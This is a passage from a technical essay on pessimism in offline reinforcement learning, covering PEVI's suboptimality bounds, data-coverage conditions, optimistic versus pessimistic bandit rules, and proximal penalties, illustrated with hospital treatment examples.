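for every state, action and step at once. The penalty has to cover only the error that arises at one step. The backward calculation takes care of errors from later steps, because $\hat V_{h+1}$ already includes their penalties.

Theorem 4.2 then says that if the penalty is an uncertainty quantifier, PEVI's policy satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

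with probability at least $1-\delta$. The expectation follows the path of the best policy, so the limit is twice the total penalty that this policy would meet on its way. With a single step, it becomes the $2b(a^*)$ of the bandit. In the two-step example, the best policy waits and then gives the usual treatment, and each decision has a penalty of about 0.08, so PEVI loses at most 0.33.

The proof returns to the three-part decomposition of the loss into spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error. All three depend on the learner's error at each step, $\iota_h = T_h - \hat Q_h$, where $\hat Q_h$ is the score after the penalty and truncation. When the penalty is large enough, this error always lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$:

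- The error cannot be negative. The estimate exceeds $T_h$ by at most $\Gamma_h$, and the learner then subtracts $\Gamma_h$, so the score is no higher than $T_h$. Truncation might raise a negative score to zero, but $T_h$ is never below zero either.
- The error cannot exceed $2\Gamma_h$. In the worst case, the estimate is already too low by $\Gamma_h$ and the learner subtracts $\Gamma_h$ again.

The spurious correlation is minus the sum of these errors along the learned policy's path. Since no error is negative, this term is zero or less wherever the learned policy goes. The guarantee is possible because the learner does not need to know whether the data cover that path. The optimization error is also zero or less, because the policy always takes the action with the highest score. The remaining term, the intrinsic uncertainty, is the sum of the errors along the best policy's path, so it is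 at most twice the sum of the penalties along that path.

By the same reasoning, the penalty prevents the disappointment of the optimizer's curse. The learner's estimate of its policy's value minus the true value equals the spurious correlation. With high probability the penalty keeps this at or below zero, so the policy is at least as good as estimated. In the example, PEVI predicts a value of 0.44 and achieves 0.60.

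### Building a penalty from the data

Theorem 4.2 applies to any Markov decision process, but it does not supply the penalty. Jin and colleagues construct one for *linear* Markov decision processes, in which a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward and the transition probabilities must both be linear in these features. The learner can then estimate values by a regression on the features, and its penalty is

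$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\, \phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top$$

where $K$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $\tau$ numbers them, $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the regression, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. In Bayesian terms, the square root, written $u_h(s,a)$ from here on, is the standard deviation of the estimate after seeing the data, if the regression noise has a variance of 1.

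Suppose that 100 records have the feature vector (1, 0) and one record has (0, 1). With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $0.10\beta$ for (1, 0) and $0.71\beta$ for (0, 1). An action with features (0.8, 0.6) appears nowhere in the data, but the learner can still compute a penalty of $0.43\beta$ for it from the records that share its features.

A table of states and actions is the special case in which each combination has a feature of its own. The matrix then just counts records, and the penalty becomes

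$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a) + \lambda}}$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the combination appears at step $h$. It shrinks with the number of records in the same way as Hoeffding's margin.

Theorem 4.4 proves that this penalty is an uncertainty quantifier if $\lambda = 1$ and

$$\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\delta)}$$

for some constant $c$. Let $U$ be the total uncertainty that the best policy would meet on its path, on average:

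$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[u_1(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + u_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

By Theorem 4.2, PEVI then loses at most $2\beta U$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Theorem 4.4 does not give a value for $c$, and its formula for $\beta$ can produce very large penalties. With 10 features, 10 steps, 10,000 trajectories and a failure probability of 5%, $\beta$ is about $418c$. If $c$ were 1, then in a table, a combination with 10,000 records would still have a penalty of 4.2, even though the total reward cannot exceed 10. The theorem shows how the penalty should shrink with data, but its $\beta$ is a poor guide to how much pessimism to use.

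Part of $\beta$ comes from using the same data twice. The learner computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the dataset and then reuses the dataset to estimate values at step $h$, so the margin has to hold for every value function the algorithm might have produced. Jin and colleagues also analyse a version that splits the trajectories into $H$ groups and uses a different group at each step. This cuts $\beta$ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, but each estimate then uses only $K/H$ trajectories, which raises the limit on the loss by a factor of about $\sqrt H$. Splitting therefore lowers the limit when there are more features than steps.

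If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks steadily as trajectories accumulate. Corollary 4.5 requires the data to contain, in every feature direction that the best policy uses, an amount of information that grows in proportion to $K$. With high probability, PEVI then satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c'\, d^{3/2} H^2 \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4dHK/\delta)}{K}}$$

for another constant $c'$. Four times as many trajectories roughly halve the limit, while doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. If the best policy uses only a few feature directions, $d^{3/2}$ falls to $d$.

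Jin and colleagues call Theorem 4.4 "assumption-free" because it does not require the data to cover any particular states or actions. If coverage is poor, the limit on the loss is large. The theorem also holds if the people who collected the data chose their actions adaptively, for example by improving their policy as they went along.

The theorem assumes that the process is linear in the chosen features, and that rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action. Its guarantee therefore does not cover the bias that arises when doctors act on information missing from the records.

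### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Pessimism reduces how much the dataset must cover. The coverage ratio of a policy $\pi$, also called its *concentrability coefficient* $C^\pi$, is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. The guarantee for a naive learner requires all-policy coverage, which means that a single finite bound on $C^\pi$ holds for every policy the learner might choose. With pessimism, the guarantee requires only that $C^\pi$ be finite for one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage.

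Jiang and Xie give guarantees for a naive method and a pessimistic one that differ mainly in this coefficient. With $n$ records, the naive method's limit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max_\pi C^\pi}{n}}$$

The bound for the pessimistic method limits how far the learned policy can fall short of a comparison policy $\pi$. It depends on $C^\pi$ for that one policy rather than on the maximum over policies. The comparison policy can be chosen after training, and the learner does not need to know it.

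The difference can be very large in a tree-shaped problem that Jiang and Xie describe, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 paths. However people collect the data, at least one path must make up no more than 1/1,048,576 of the records at the last step, so the largest coefficient is at least 1,048,576. But if half of the recorded trajectories follow the best path, the coefficient for the best policy is only 2. The data needed for a given guarantee is proportional to the coefficient, so the naive method's guarantee would require about 500,000 times as much data.

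Coverage is easier when a few features govern all the transitions, as in a linear Markov decision process. A suitable dataset can then cover every policy with a coefficient of at most the number of features times the number of actions. But collecting such a dataset is rarely possible in a hospital.

A policy can have single-policy coverage even if nobody has followed it from start to finish. Another problem from Jiang and Xie has a single state and two actions. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between the actions at random for 20 steps. If the best policy always takes the first action, the chance that a recorded trajectory matches it throughout is again 1 in 1,048,576. But half of the records show the first action, so the coefficient is only 2. The learner needs records of each decision along the best policy's path, and these can come from different trajectories.

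### Doing better than the behaviour policy

For the same reason, a pessimistic learner can beat the people whose decisions it learned from. Jin and colleagues note that the limit on PEVI's loss does not depend on how often the behaviour policy made bad decisions, as long as it also made good ones often enough.

Suppose doctors gave an old treatment to 9,500 patients and a new one to 500, and the survival rates in the records match the true rates of 60% and 80%. The doctors' policy saves 61% of patients. With two actions and a failure probability of 5%, the penalty is 0.015 for the old treatment and 0.066 for the new one, so their lower bounds are 0.585 and 0.734. The learner picks the new treatment and saves 80%. A learner that copied the most common decision would save 60%, and more data of the same kind would not improve that result.

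The learner needs enough records of the new treatment to choose it, even though it is better. If only 20 patients had received it, the penalty would be 0.33, the treatment's lower bound would be 0.47, and the learner would stay with the old treatment. It would switch to the new one at about 48 records.

For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues express this through the coefficient of the best action, $C^*$, which is 1 divided by its share of the data. They prove that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the pessimistic learner satisfies

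$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{C^* \ln(2k/\delta)}{N}}$$

when $N$ is at least $8C^*\ln(1/\delta)$. In the example, the new treatment's share is 5%, so $C^*$ is 20 and the limit is about 0.19. The bad actions affect this limit only through the logarithm of the total number of actions, $k$, however few records they have.

They also found that whether a learner can do better depends on the dataset. If the best action makes up at most half of the data, so that $C^*$ is 2 or more, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. If the best action makes up more than half, picking the most common action works far better. When the best action's share is at least two thirds, the average loss from this method is at most 0.003 with 100 records. That loss falls exponentially as records accumulate, while the limit on the pessimistic learner's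 loss falls only as one over the square root of the number of records.

A learner cannot tell from the records whether the best action dominates the data or is rare, because the most common action may be common only out of habit. A very large penalty makes the learner pick the most common action, and a very small one makes it largely ignore uncertainty. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single choice of $\delta$, which sets the size of the penalty, gives the best possible rate in both cases.

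This conflict disappears in a *contextual bandit*, which has several states but still only one decision. With $S$ states, they show that the pessimistic learner's average loss is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^* - 1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

and that no method can do better in the worst case. If experts who always choose the best action produced the data, $C^*$ is at its minimum of 1 and the first term vanishes. Ten times as much data then cuts the limit to a tenth, where the usual square-root rate would cut it only to about a third. The term $S/N$ remains because some states may not appear in the data at all, and even perfect demonstrations cannot help a learner in a state that they never reach.

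For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues found a similar pattern but could not fully close the gap between what their algorithm achieves and what is possible. The amount of data required under their upper limit is up to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the amount required under their lower limit, or up to 10,000 times with a discount factor of 0.99.

### The loss that no method can avoid

PEVI's guarantee still contains the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove it in general. According to their Theorem 4.7, for any algorithm there is a linear Markov decision process and a dataset for which

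$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)}{U}\right] \;\ge\; c$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the algorithm, and $U$ is the same total uncertainty that appears in PEVI's upper limit of $2\beta U$.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, only the action taken at the first step matters. It leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. In one environment, action 1 is slightly more likely than the others to reach the good state, and in the other, action 2 is. A small dataset looks much the same in either case, so any rule that usually chooses correctly in one environment must often choose wrongly in the other.

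For example, suppose the better action succeeds 55% of the time and the alternative 45%, and 10 rewarded steps follow. A wrong choice loses 1 point on average. If the dataset contains 25 trials of each action, any rule will choose wrongly at least 24% of the time in one of the environments. With 100 trials of each, this minimum falls to about 8%. A better algorithm cannot lower these minimums because the dataset lacks the information it would need.

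Up to the factor $\beta$ and constants, PEVI therefore does as well as any method can in the worst case. But $\beta$ grows with the number of features and steps, so this leaves considerable room for improvement. Some problems are also easier than the worst case. If one action succeeded 90% of the time and the other 10%, 25 trials of each would almost always be enough to identify the better one. The result also leaves open whether a method without a penalty could do equally well in the worst case.

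### Tighter bounds and larger problems

Later work has reduced some of the slack. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results from 2018 to 2025, describes the problem with a table of states as settled, because researchers have found a pessimistic method whose data requirements match the lower limit. The theory is less complete for learners that must generalise between states.

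Li and colleagues found one reason PEVI's penalty is larger than necessary: it penalises every state separately, as if the estimates could be too high in all of them at once. Suppose that under the best policy half of patients have the feature vector (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), and that the data contain little information about the second feature's effect. If the learner overestimates that effect, it overrates the policy for the first group and underrates it for the second, and the errors cancel in the average. A single penalty on the average leaves this uncertainty out. If the data carry 100 times as much information about the first feature as about the second, the penalty on the average is about a tenth of the average of the separate penalties.

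Their method works for a single decision and requires knowing in advance how common each kind of patient will be. PEVI's guarantee is weaker, but it holds for any mix of patients because PEVI is cautious in every state. For a hospital whose future patients may differ from its past ones, the broader guarantee might be worth the extra caution.

Li and colleagues also compared different shapes for the set of reward models that the learner treats as plausible. A box in suitably rescaled coordinates came close to the best possible guarantee on every class of problems they considered, while an ellipsoid, which several earlier methods use, did so on only some.

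When the features are not known in advance, the learner needs another way to build a lower bound. The error in a policy's estimated value depends on the policy's coefficient $C^\pi$, but Jiang and Xie explain that the learner can't subtract a margin based on $C^\pi$. The coefficient depends on which states the policy would visit, and the learner doesn't know this in a problem with many steps.

The alternative they describe is *version-space pessimism*. The learner starts with a large set of candidate value functions. For each policy, it keeps all the candidates that fit the Bellman equation on the data to within the expected error, then scores the policy by the lowest value any of them gives. The remaining candidates nearly agree where data are plentiful, so the score is close to the true value. They differ widely where data are scarce, which makes the score low. The penalty comes from this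 disagreement, so the learner never has to compute $C^\pi$.

The resulting guarantee again depends on the coverage of just one comparison policy. Finding the best policy this way would require searching every possible policy, which is impractical, but Jiang and Xie describe a version that improves the policy gradually and can run efficiently when the value functions are linear.

These extensions assume that the set of candidate functions contains the true value function of every policy under consideration. For the comparison policy, the set must also be *Bellman complete*, which means that applying one step of the backward calculation to any function in the set gives another function in the set. A larger neural network may not be Bellman complete even when a smaller one is, because the result for each added function must also be in the set. In supervised learning, by contrast, adding functions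 cannot worsen the best available fit.

Good coverage cannot make up for a poor set of candidate value functions. Che lists combinations of assumptions for which researchers have either found an algorithm that needs a reasonable amount of data or proved that none exists. Single-policy coverage is enough in a linear Markov decision process and, if the rewards are deterministic, with linear functions that are Bellman complete. But it is not enough if the learner knows only that its candidates include the value function of one good policy, even when the data consist of complete trajectories. Some problems of this kind need an impractically large dataset whatever algorithm the learner uses, pessimistic or not.

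## Whether pessimism is strictly necessary

A large enough penalty limits the loss when the data cover one good policy, but this doesn't prove that a learner needs a penalty. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that, by a standard worst-case measure, optimistic learners and learners that ignore uncertainty do about as well as pessimistic ones. Recent reference works nevertheless treat the need for pessimism as settled. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes optimistic methods as "inherently inapplicable" offline, and Steier calls optimism there "counterproductive".

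The usual case for pessimism rests on five premises:

1. The learner cannot test a policy before deployment or correct it afterwards.
2. The data cover some of the available policies poorly.
3. Choosing the highest estimate favours policies that the learner has overestimated.
4. Good policies are rare, so a poorly covered policy with a high estimate is probably bad.
5. Deploying a bad policy matters more than missing a better one.

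If all five premises are true, the learner should lower its estimates where it has little data. Buckman and colleagues argue explicitly for those about coverage, overestimation and rarity. They judge algorithms by worst-case performance from the start, which builds in a preference similar to the premise that bad deployments matter more than missed gains, though they don't argue for that premise.

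### If the learner can keep learning

Offline learning rules out testing by definition, but a hospital that adopts a treatment rule will see what happens to its patients and could use those results to revise the rule.

In the earlier example, an old treatment has a 60% survival rate and a new one has a rate of 80%, but only 20 patients have received the new one. The pessimistic learner stays with the old treatment, so about 200 more people die for every 1,000 future patients. An optimistic learner adds the margin of 0.33 instead of subtracting it, so it scores the new treatment at 1.13 and uses it. If the new treatment's survival rate were only 40%, the optimistic learner would still try it, because its score would be 0.73 against about 0.62 for the old one. After about 28 more patients, the margin would have shrunk enough for the old treatment to rank first again. About six more of those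 patients would have died than if they had all received the old treatment.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) analyses learners that start with a fixed dataset and then make a series of decisions. The optimistic rule UCB is optimal when measured by worst-case total loss. The pessimistic rule does badly when the best action has the fewest records and all the others have fixed, known rewards, because it may never try the best action. When few decisions remain, the unavoidable loss depends on how many records the least-observed action has.

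So the argument can support optimism if the learner can correct its mistakes. Correcting them requires someone to record the outcomes and update the policy while many decisions remain. A hospital that installs a rule and leaves it unchanged for a year is in the offline setting for that year.

### If coverage is good or the estimates are already corrected

Coverage can be good if people collect data widely, as Yarats and colleagues did in simulators. When it is, the guarantees Jiang and Xie give for naive methods apply, and the learner may not need a penalty.

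Choosing the highest estimate also causes no disappointment on average if the learner has already pulled its noisier estimates towards an accurate prior, as Smith and Winkler proposed. A further penalty would then correct the same error twice.

### If good policies are not rare

Even an overestimated policy may be the best one available. Steier acknowledges that pessimistic methods avoid poorly covered regions even when the true value of those regions might be high. The premise about rarity is meant to show that such cases are unusual, but their frequency depends on how many of the poorly covered policies are good, which depends on why the data lack those policies.

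Suppose two drugs each appear in only 20 of a hospital's records. Doctors avoid one because they have seen it do harm, and rarely use the other because it reached the market last month. A penalty based on counts treats the two drugs alike, even though the small number of records is evidence against the first and almost no evidence either way about the second.

### If a missed gain matters as much as a bad deployment

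Jiang and Xie point out that a learner can prepare for the worst in two ways, which can lead to different choices. It can maximise the lowest reward it might receive, or minimise its largest possible regret, meaning the most it might lose compared with the best action.

Suppose the data show that action A is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and action B between 0.2 and 0.8. A learner that maximises its lowest possible reward picks A. But if A is worth 0.4 and B 0.8, picking A loses 0.4. Picking B also loses at most 0.4, when B is worth 0.2 and A 0.6. The two actions therefore have the same worst-case regret, even though B's range is three times as wide. Choosing between them with a fair coin would halve the largest expected regret to 0.2.

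With two actions and no randomising, the action whose range has the higher midpoint always has the smallest worst-case regret. If the ranges extend equally far above and below the estimates, this is the naive choice. So if bad deployments and missed gains matter equally, there may be no reason to penalise uncertainty. The two goals still lead to the same choice in many cases. In the 1,000-action bandit, both lead to the good action, which could lose at most about 0.03, whereas any other could lose 1.

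Jiang and Xie call the choice of goal a matter of preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, a paper in decision theory that Xiao and colleagues cite, showed which preferences lead to pessimism. Two of their conditions are central:

- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between two options, they like a mixture of the two at least as much. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting that drug A is better and betting that drug B is better should be at least as happy to let a coin decide which bet they hold, since this gives an even chance of winning whichever drug is better.
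- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing both options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

Together with standard conditions, such as consistency between choices, these imply that the person behaves as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility within that set. This gives a reason for pessimism that does not depend on how often a method does well.

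The conditions do not determine how much pessimism to use, because the set of distributions can be large or small. It can even contain a single distribution, in which case the person maximises expected utility and isn't pessimistic at all. The conditions also don't require the set to match a 95% confidence region computed from data.

### The same worst case for optimists and pessimists

Xiao and colleagues study a bandit with $k$ actions, where action $i$ has $n_i$ records, an average reward of $\hat\mu_i$ in the data, and a true mean between 0 and 1. They compare rules that choose the action with the highest value of

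$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the naive rule. The largest adjustment considered in either direction is $\beta_\delta = \sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$, which turns the score into a lower or upper confidence bound.

Their Theorem 1 limits what any method can achieve. List the actions from fewest records to most, so that $n_1$ is the smallest count. For any method, there is a bandit with these counts in which the average loss is at least

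$$c\,\max_m \sqrt{\frac{\max(1, \ln m)}{n_m}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This is never less than $c/\sqrt{n_1}$. Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for every rule with $\alpha$ between $-\beta_\delta$ and $\beta_\delta$:

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; 12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_1}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the solution of $\delta = \sqrt{32\ln(k/\delta)/n_1}$. The two limits differ only by constants and logarithms, so all these rules are nearly *minimax optimal*, meaning no method has a much smaller loss in its worst case. The theorem still applies if the learner uses a different $\alpha$ for each action, even if the learner has no reason to be optimistic about some actions and pessimistic about others.

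Theorem 2 follows from bounding the error in each score. With high probability, every average is within $\beta_\delta/\sqrt{n_1}$ of the truth, and the adjustment moves the score by at most the same amount again, so each score is wrong by at most $2\beta_\delta/\sqrt{n_1}$. At worst, the learner underrates the best action by this much and overrates another by as much, so it loses at most $4\beta_\delta/\sqrt{n_1}$ whether the adjustment raises or lowers the scores.

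The rules share this guarantee because it depends on the least-observed action, and it is often too weak to be useful. In the 1,000-action bandit, most actions have one record, and the guarantee's upper limit on loss is more than 20, even though no loss can exceed 1. All three learners therefore satisfy the theorem, although the pessimist loses almost nothing and the naive and optimistic learners nearly always lose 0.98. The limit would drop below 1 only once each action had about 1,100 records.

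The theorems refute the claim that pessimism always has the better worst case. But they give no reason to think the naive rule is safe when some actions have only one record.

### Two environments that no rule can handle equally well

A stricter standard requires a method to do nearly as well in each environment as the best reasonable method for that environment. Xiao and colleagues use pairs of environments that mirror each other to prove that no offline method can meet this standard.

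For example, suppose one action has 100 records and another has one, and rewards vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1. In environment A, the common action is worth 0.505 and the rare one 0. In environment B, the common action is worth 0.495 and the rare one 1. The wrong choice loses 0.505 in either case. With confidence bounds set for a 5% failure probability, the average losses are:

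| Rule | Loss in A (rare action is bad) | Loss in B (rare action is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.001 | 0.491 |
| Naive | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Optimistic | 0.491 | 0.001 |

Only the difference between the two observed averages helps distinguish the environments. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests, the best rules set a threshold for this difference. Moving the threshold lowers the loss in one environment and raises it in the other. The naive rule, which ignores uncertainty, sets the threshold in the middle and so has the smallest possible worst-case loss over this pair.

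Theorem 4 extends this to any number of records. For every method there is an environment in which its loss, divided by the loss of a near-minimax-optimal rule that suits that environment, is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+4}\; e^{\,b^2/4 \,+\, b\sqrt{n}/4}$$

where $n$ is the smaller of the two counts and $b$ is a positive constant that depends on how strictly "near-optimal" is defined. This ratio grows without limit as data accumulate, and the paper concludes that any algorithm that does well in one environment suffers "arbitrarily larger regret" than the best strategy in another.

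But the ratio can be large even when the loss is tiny. In the environments used in the proof, one action is much better than the other, so with more data any sensible rule is almost certain to choose correctly. With 100 records of each action, the naive rule's average loss is less than one trillionth. The ratio is huge only because a rule suited to that environment would lose even less. The conflict matters in practice when an action has very few records, as in the table.

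### How often optimism wins

If every score is within its margin of the truth, a pessimist loses at most twice the margin of the *best* action. The same reasoning applied to an optimist shows that it loses at most twice the margin of the action that it *chooses*. Xiao and colleagues turn this into limits on the average loss. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much worse action $i$ is than the best one, and number the actions from best to worst. The limits are

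$$\text{pessimist:}\quad \min_i\left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_i}}\right) + \delta$$

$$\text{optimist:}\quad \min_i\left(\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_j}}\right) + \delta$$

The pessimistic rule needs plenty of records for one good action. The optimistic rule needs plenty for every action worse than the good ones, but none for the good ones themselves. The limit for the naive rule is small only if the data meet both conditions.

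Optimism therefore does better than pessimism when only bad actions are well observed. For example, ten treatments might have success rates of 90%, 80%, and so on down to 0%, with thousands of records for each of the five worst and one record for each of the others. The pessimist picks the best of the five well-observed treatments, which succeeds 40% of the time. The optimist picks one of the other five, all of which succeed at least 50% of the time.

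There are 252 ways to choose which five treatments are well observed, and this is the only one in which every well-observed treatment is worse than every other. Proposition 1 generalises the count. If $m$ of the $k$ actions are chosen at random to have unlimited records and the others have one, the pessimist's limit is lower than the optimist's with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

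For ten actions with five well observed, this is 251/252, or 99.6%. With two actions it is only 50%.

The proposition compares limits on the loss, and a smaller limit does not guarantee a smaller loss. In the example with ten treatments, however, pessimism also has the smaller average loss. Over all 252 cases, the success rate of the pessimist's treatment averages about 8 percentage points below the best, while the optimist's averages more than 25 points below.

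In Xiao and colleagues' simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the best or tenth-best action supplied 30% of the data and the other actions shared the rest. Optimism did best when the data collector almost never tried the top action, or the top ten, and tried all the others equally often. With two actions, each approach was best in about half of the cases. When a random half or quarter of the actions were well observed, the share of cases in which pessimism was best rose quickly towards 100% as the number of actions grew.

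These results depend on the well-observed actions being a random selection. If doctors choose well, pessimism is safer than in these results, because the treatments they often use are better than average. But if a whole class of treatments is new, all the well-observed options may be worse than it, and the 1-in-252 case becomes quite likely.

### Choosing a standard that favours pessimism

Whether optimistic and pessimistic rules have the same worst case depends on which environments are allowed. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each action and let any action be the best, including one seen only once. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead require the best action to make up a certain share of the data. Under this condition, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks towards zero as the data grows, while the naive rule's loss can stay large. The two results are compatible, and the second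 is more relevant when people have used the best action reasonably often.

To justify pessimism, Xiao and colleagues divide the loss in each environment by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if the learner knew which action was best. This difficulty is roughly $1/\sqrt{n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the number of records of the best action. The pessimistic rule is near optimal by this standard because its loss is never more than about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ times the difficulty, where $n$ is the total number of records.

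The naive and optimistic rules have no such limit. Suppose the best action is better than the only alternative by 0.1, and the alternative has one record. The naive rule then loses at least 0.046 on average and the optimistic rule at least 0.05, however many records the best action has. With a million records of the best action, the difficulty is about 0.001, so both losses are roughly 50 times the difficulty.

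This standard favours pessimism partly by design. It allows large losses when the best action has few records, which is when pessimistic algorithms do badly. In environment B above, the pessimistic algorithm loses 0.491, but the loss counts as acceptable because the best action has one record and the difficulty is about 1. Someone who worried mainly about overlooking new treatments would not accept that standard. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as only a characterisation of when pessimism is beneficial, which is when the data are informative about the best action's value.

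### Optimal does not mean necessary

Jin and colleagues' lower limit has the same structure, since it divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Because it applies to every algorithm, pessimistic or not, it cannot show that methods without a penalty do worse. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) builds on the same hard example to prove a more refined lower limit for problems with many steps, which also applies to every algorithm.

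Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as "optimal", but later work sometimes cites them for a stronger claim. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, writes that they established "the information-theoretic necessity of pessimism" and proved that any algorithm without pessimistic corrections needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jin and colleagues' lower bound does not distinguish algorithms with pessimistic corrections from those without, and it contains no exponential term.

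Upadhyay's experiments also show that a penalty does not always help. On four simulated robot tasks, the average score fell from 57.7 with the penalty coefficient at zero to 54.5, 48.0 and 45.3 as the coefficient rose to 0.5, 1 and 2. These figures come from one training run per task and setting. Even without the penalty, the method was still cautious, because it learned its values without querying actions outside the data.

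To prove that pessimism is necessary, one would have to show that every method without it fails at something that a pessimistic method achieves. The results of Xiao and colleagues rule out such a proof for the ordinary worst case with fixed counts, but a proof becomes possible if the learner has to meet a more specific requirement.

### When pessimism is unavoidable

Suppose a hospital requires a small loss whenever the data cover the best action well, even if they include few records of the others. This requirement applies in environment A, where the best action has 100 records, but not in environment B, where the best action has only one. The learner can't reliably tell which environment it is in. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, any rule that loses at most 0.01 on average in A must therefore lose at least 0.43 on average in B. It has to reject B's best action about 85% of the time, even though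 that action is twice as good as the alternative.

A learner that meets this requirement must therefore act pessimistically, whether or not it calculates a penalty. Better algorithms cannot remove the loss from this pessimism, because the dataset doesn't contain the information to distinguish the two environments. More records of the rare action, or a chance to try it on a few patients, would reduce that loss. Without either, the hospital can avoid pessimism only by accepting a larger loss in cases where its records already identify a good treatment.

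## Penalising uncertainty compared with staying close to the data

Buckman and colleagues divide pessimistic methods into two families. *Uncertainty-aware* methods, such as PEVI, subtract more from a value estimate when the data leave it less certain. *Proximal* methods subtract more when a policy departs further from the behaviour policy. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues argued that uncertainty-aware methods are strictly better and would make proximal ones obsolete. Six years later, a method built on a proximal penalty has some of the best scores on standard benchmarks, and measuring a neural network's uncertainty is still difficult.

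### Two penalties with a common origin

Both families start from the naive estimate. Let $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ be the average rewards and the transition frequencies in the data, and let $\hat\pi$ be the behaviour policy as it appears in the data. An uncertainty-aware learner estimates the value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ by solving

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \alpha\, u^\pi(s)$$

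for all states at once. A proximal learner changes only the last term:

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \alpha\,\frac{\text{TV}_s(\pi,\hat\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The pessimism coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 both learners are naive. The term $u^\pi(s)$ bounds the error at one step, such as Hoeffding's margin averaged over the policy's actions. $\text{TV}_s$ is the total variation distance, the share of decisions in state $s$ that the new policy changes. If doctors give a drug to 30% of patients in some state and the new rule gives it to all of them, the distance is 0.7.

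The proximal penalty is a crude form of the uncertainty penalty. To show this, Buckman and colleagues write the uncertainty of a policy's value, $\mu^\pi$, as the uncertainty of the behaviour policy's value plus a correction for the decisions that differ. In each state the correction is

$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a|s) - \hat\pi(a|s)\big]\, m(s,a)$$

where $m(s,a)$ is the uncertainty from taking action $a$ once and following the behaviour policy afterwards. The corrections add up along the path of $\pi$, with later ones discounted.

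They then simplify the correction by replacing $m(s,a)$ with its largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and keeping only the positive terms, which are for actions that $\pi$ takes more often than the behaviour policy. This gives the proximal penalty, $\text{TV}_s(\pi,\hat\pi)/(1-\gamma)^2$. The behaviour policy's own uncertainty is the same whichever policy the learner considers, so it doesn't affect the choice. A proximal learner therefore treats every departure from the data as if it knew nothing about the result. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty multiplies the total variation distance by 10,000, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

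Keeping only the positive terms is essential. A policy that takes some actions more often must take others less often, so if the negative terms were kept too and $m$ were the same for every action, the terms would cancel. Every policy would then have the same penalty, and the learner would make the naive choice.

For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every policy's estimate doesn't change which policy the learner picks. In the earlier table of options A, B and C, the learner loses 9 points by picking the overrated option C. If it first subtracts 11 from every score, it no longer overrates any option, but C still has the highest score, so the loss is still 9. Subtracting a constant at every *step* can change the choice, because it lowers the value of long episodes more than short ones. The learner would favour policies that end episodes sooner, which in a hospital could mean policies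 under which patients die sooner.

### What the proximal penalty costs

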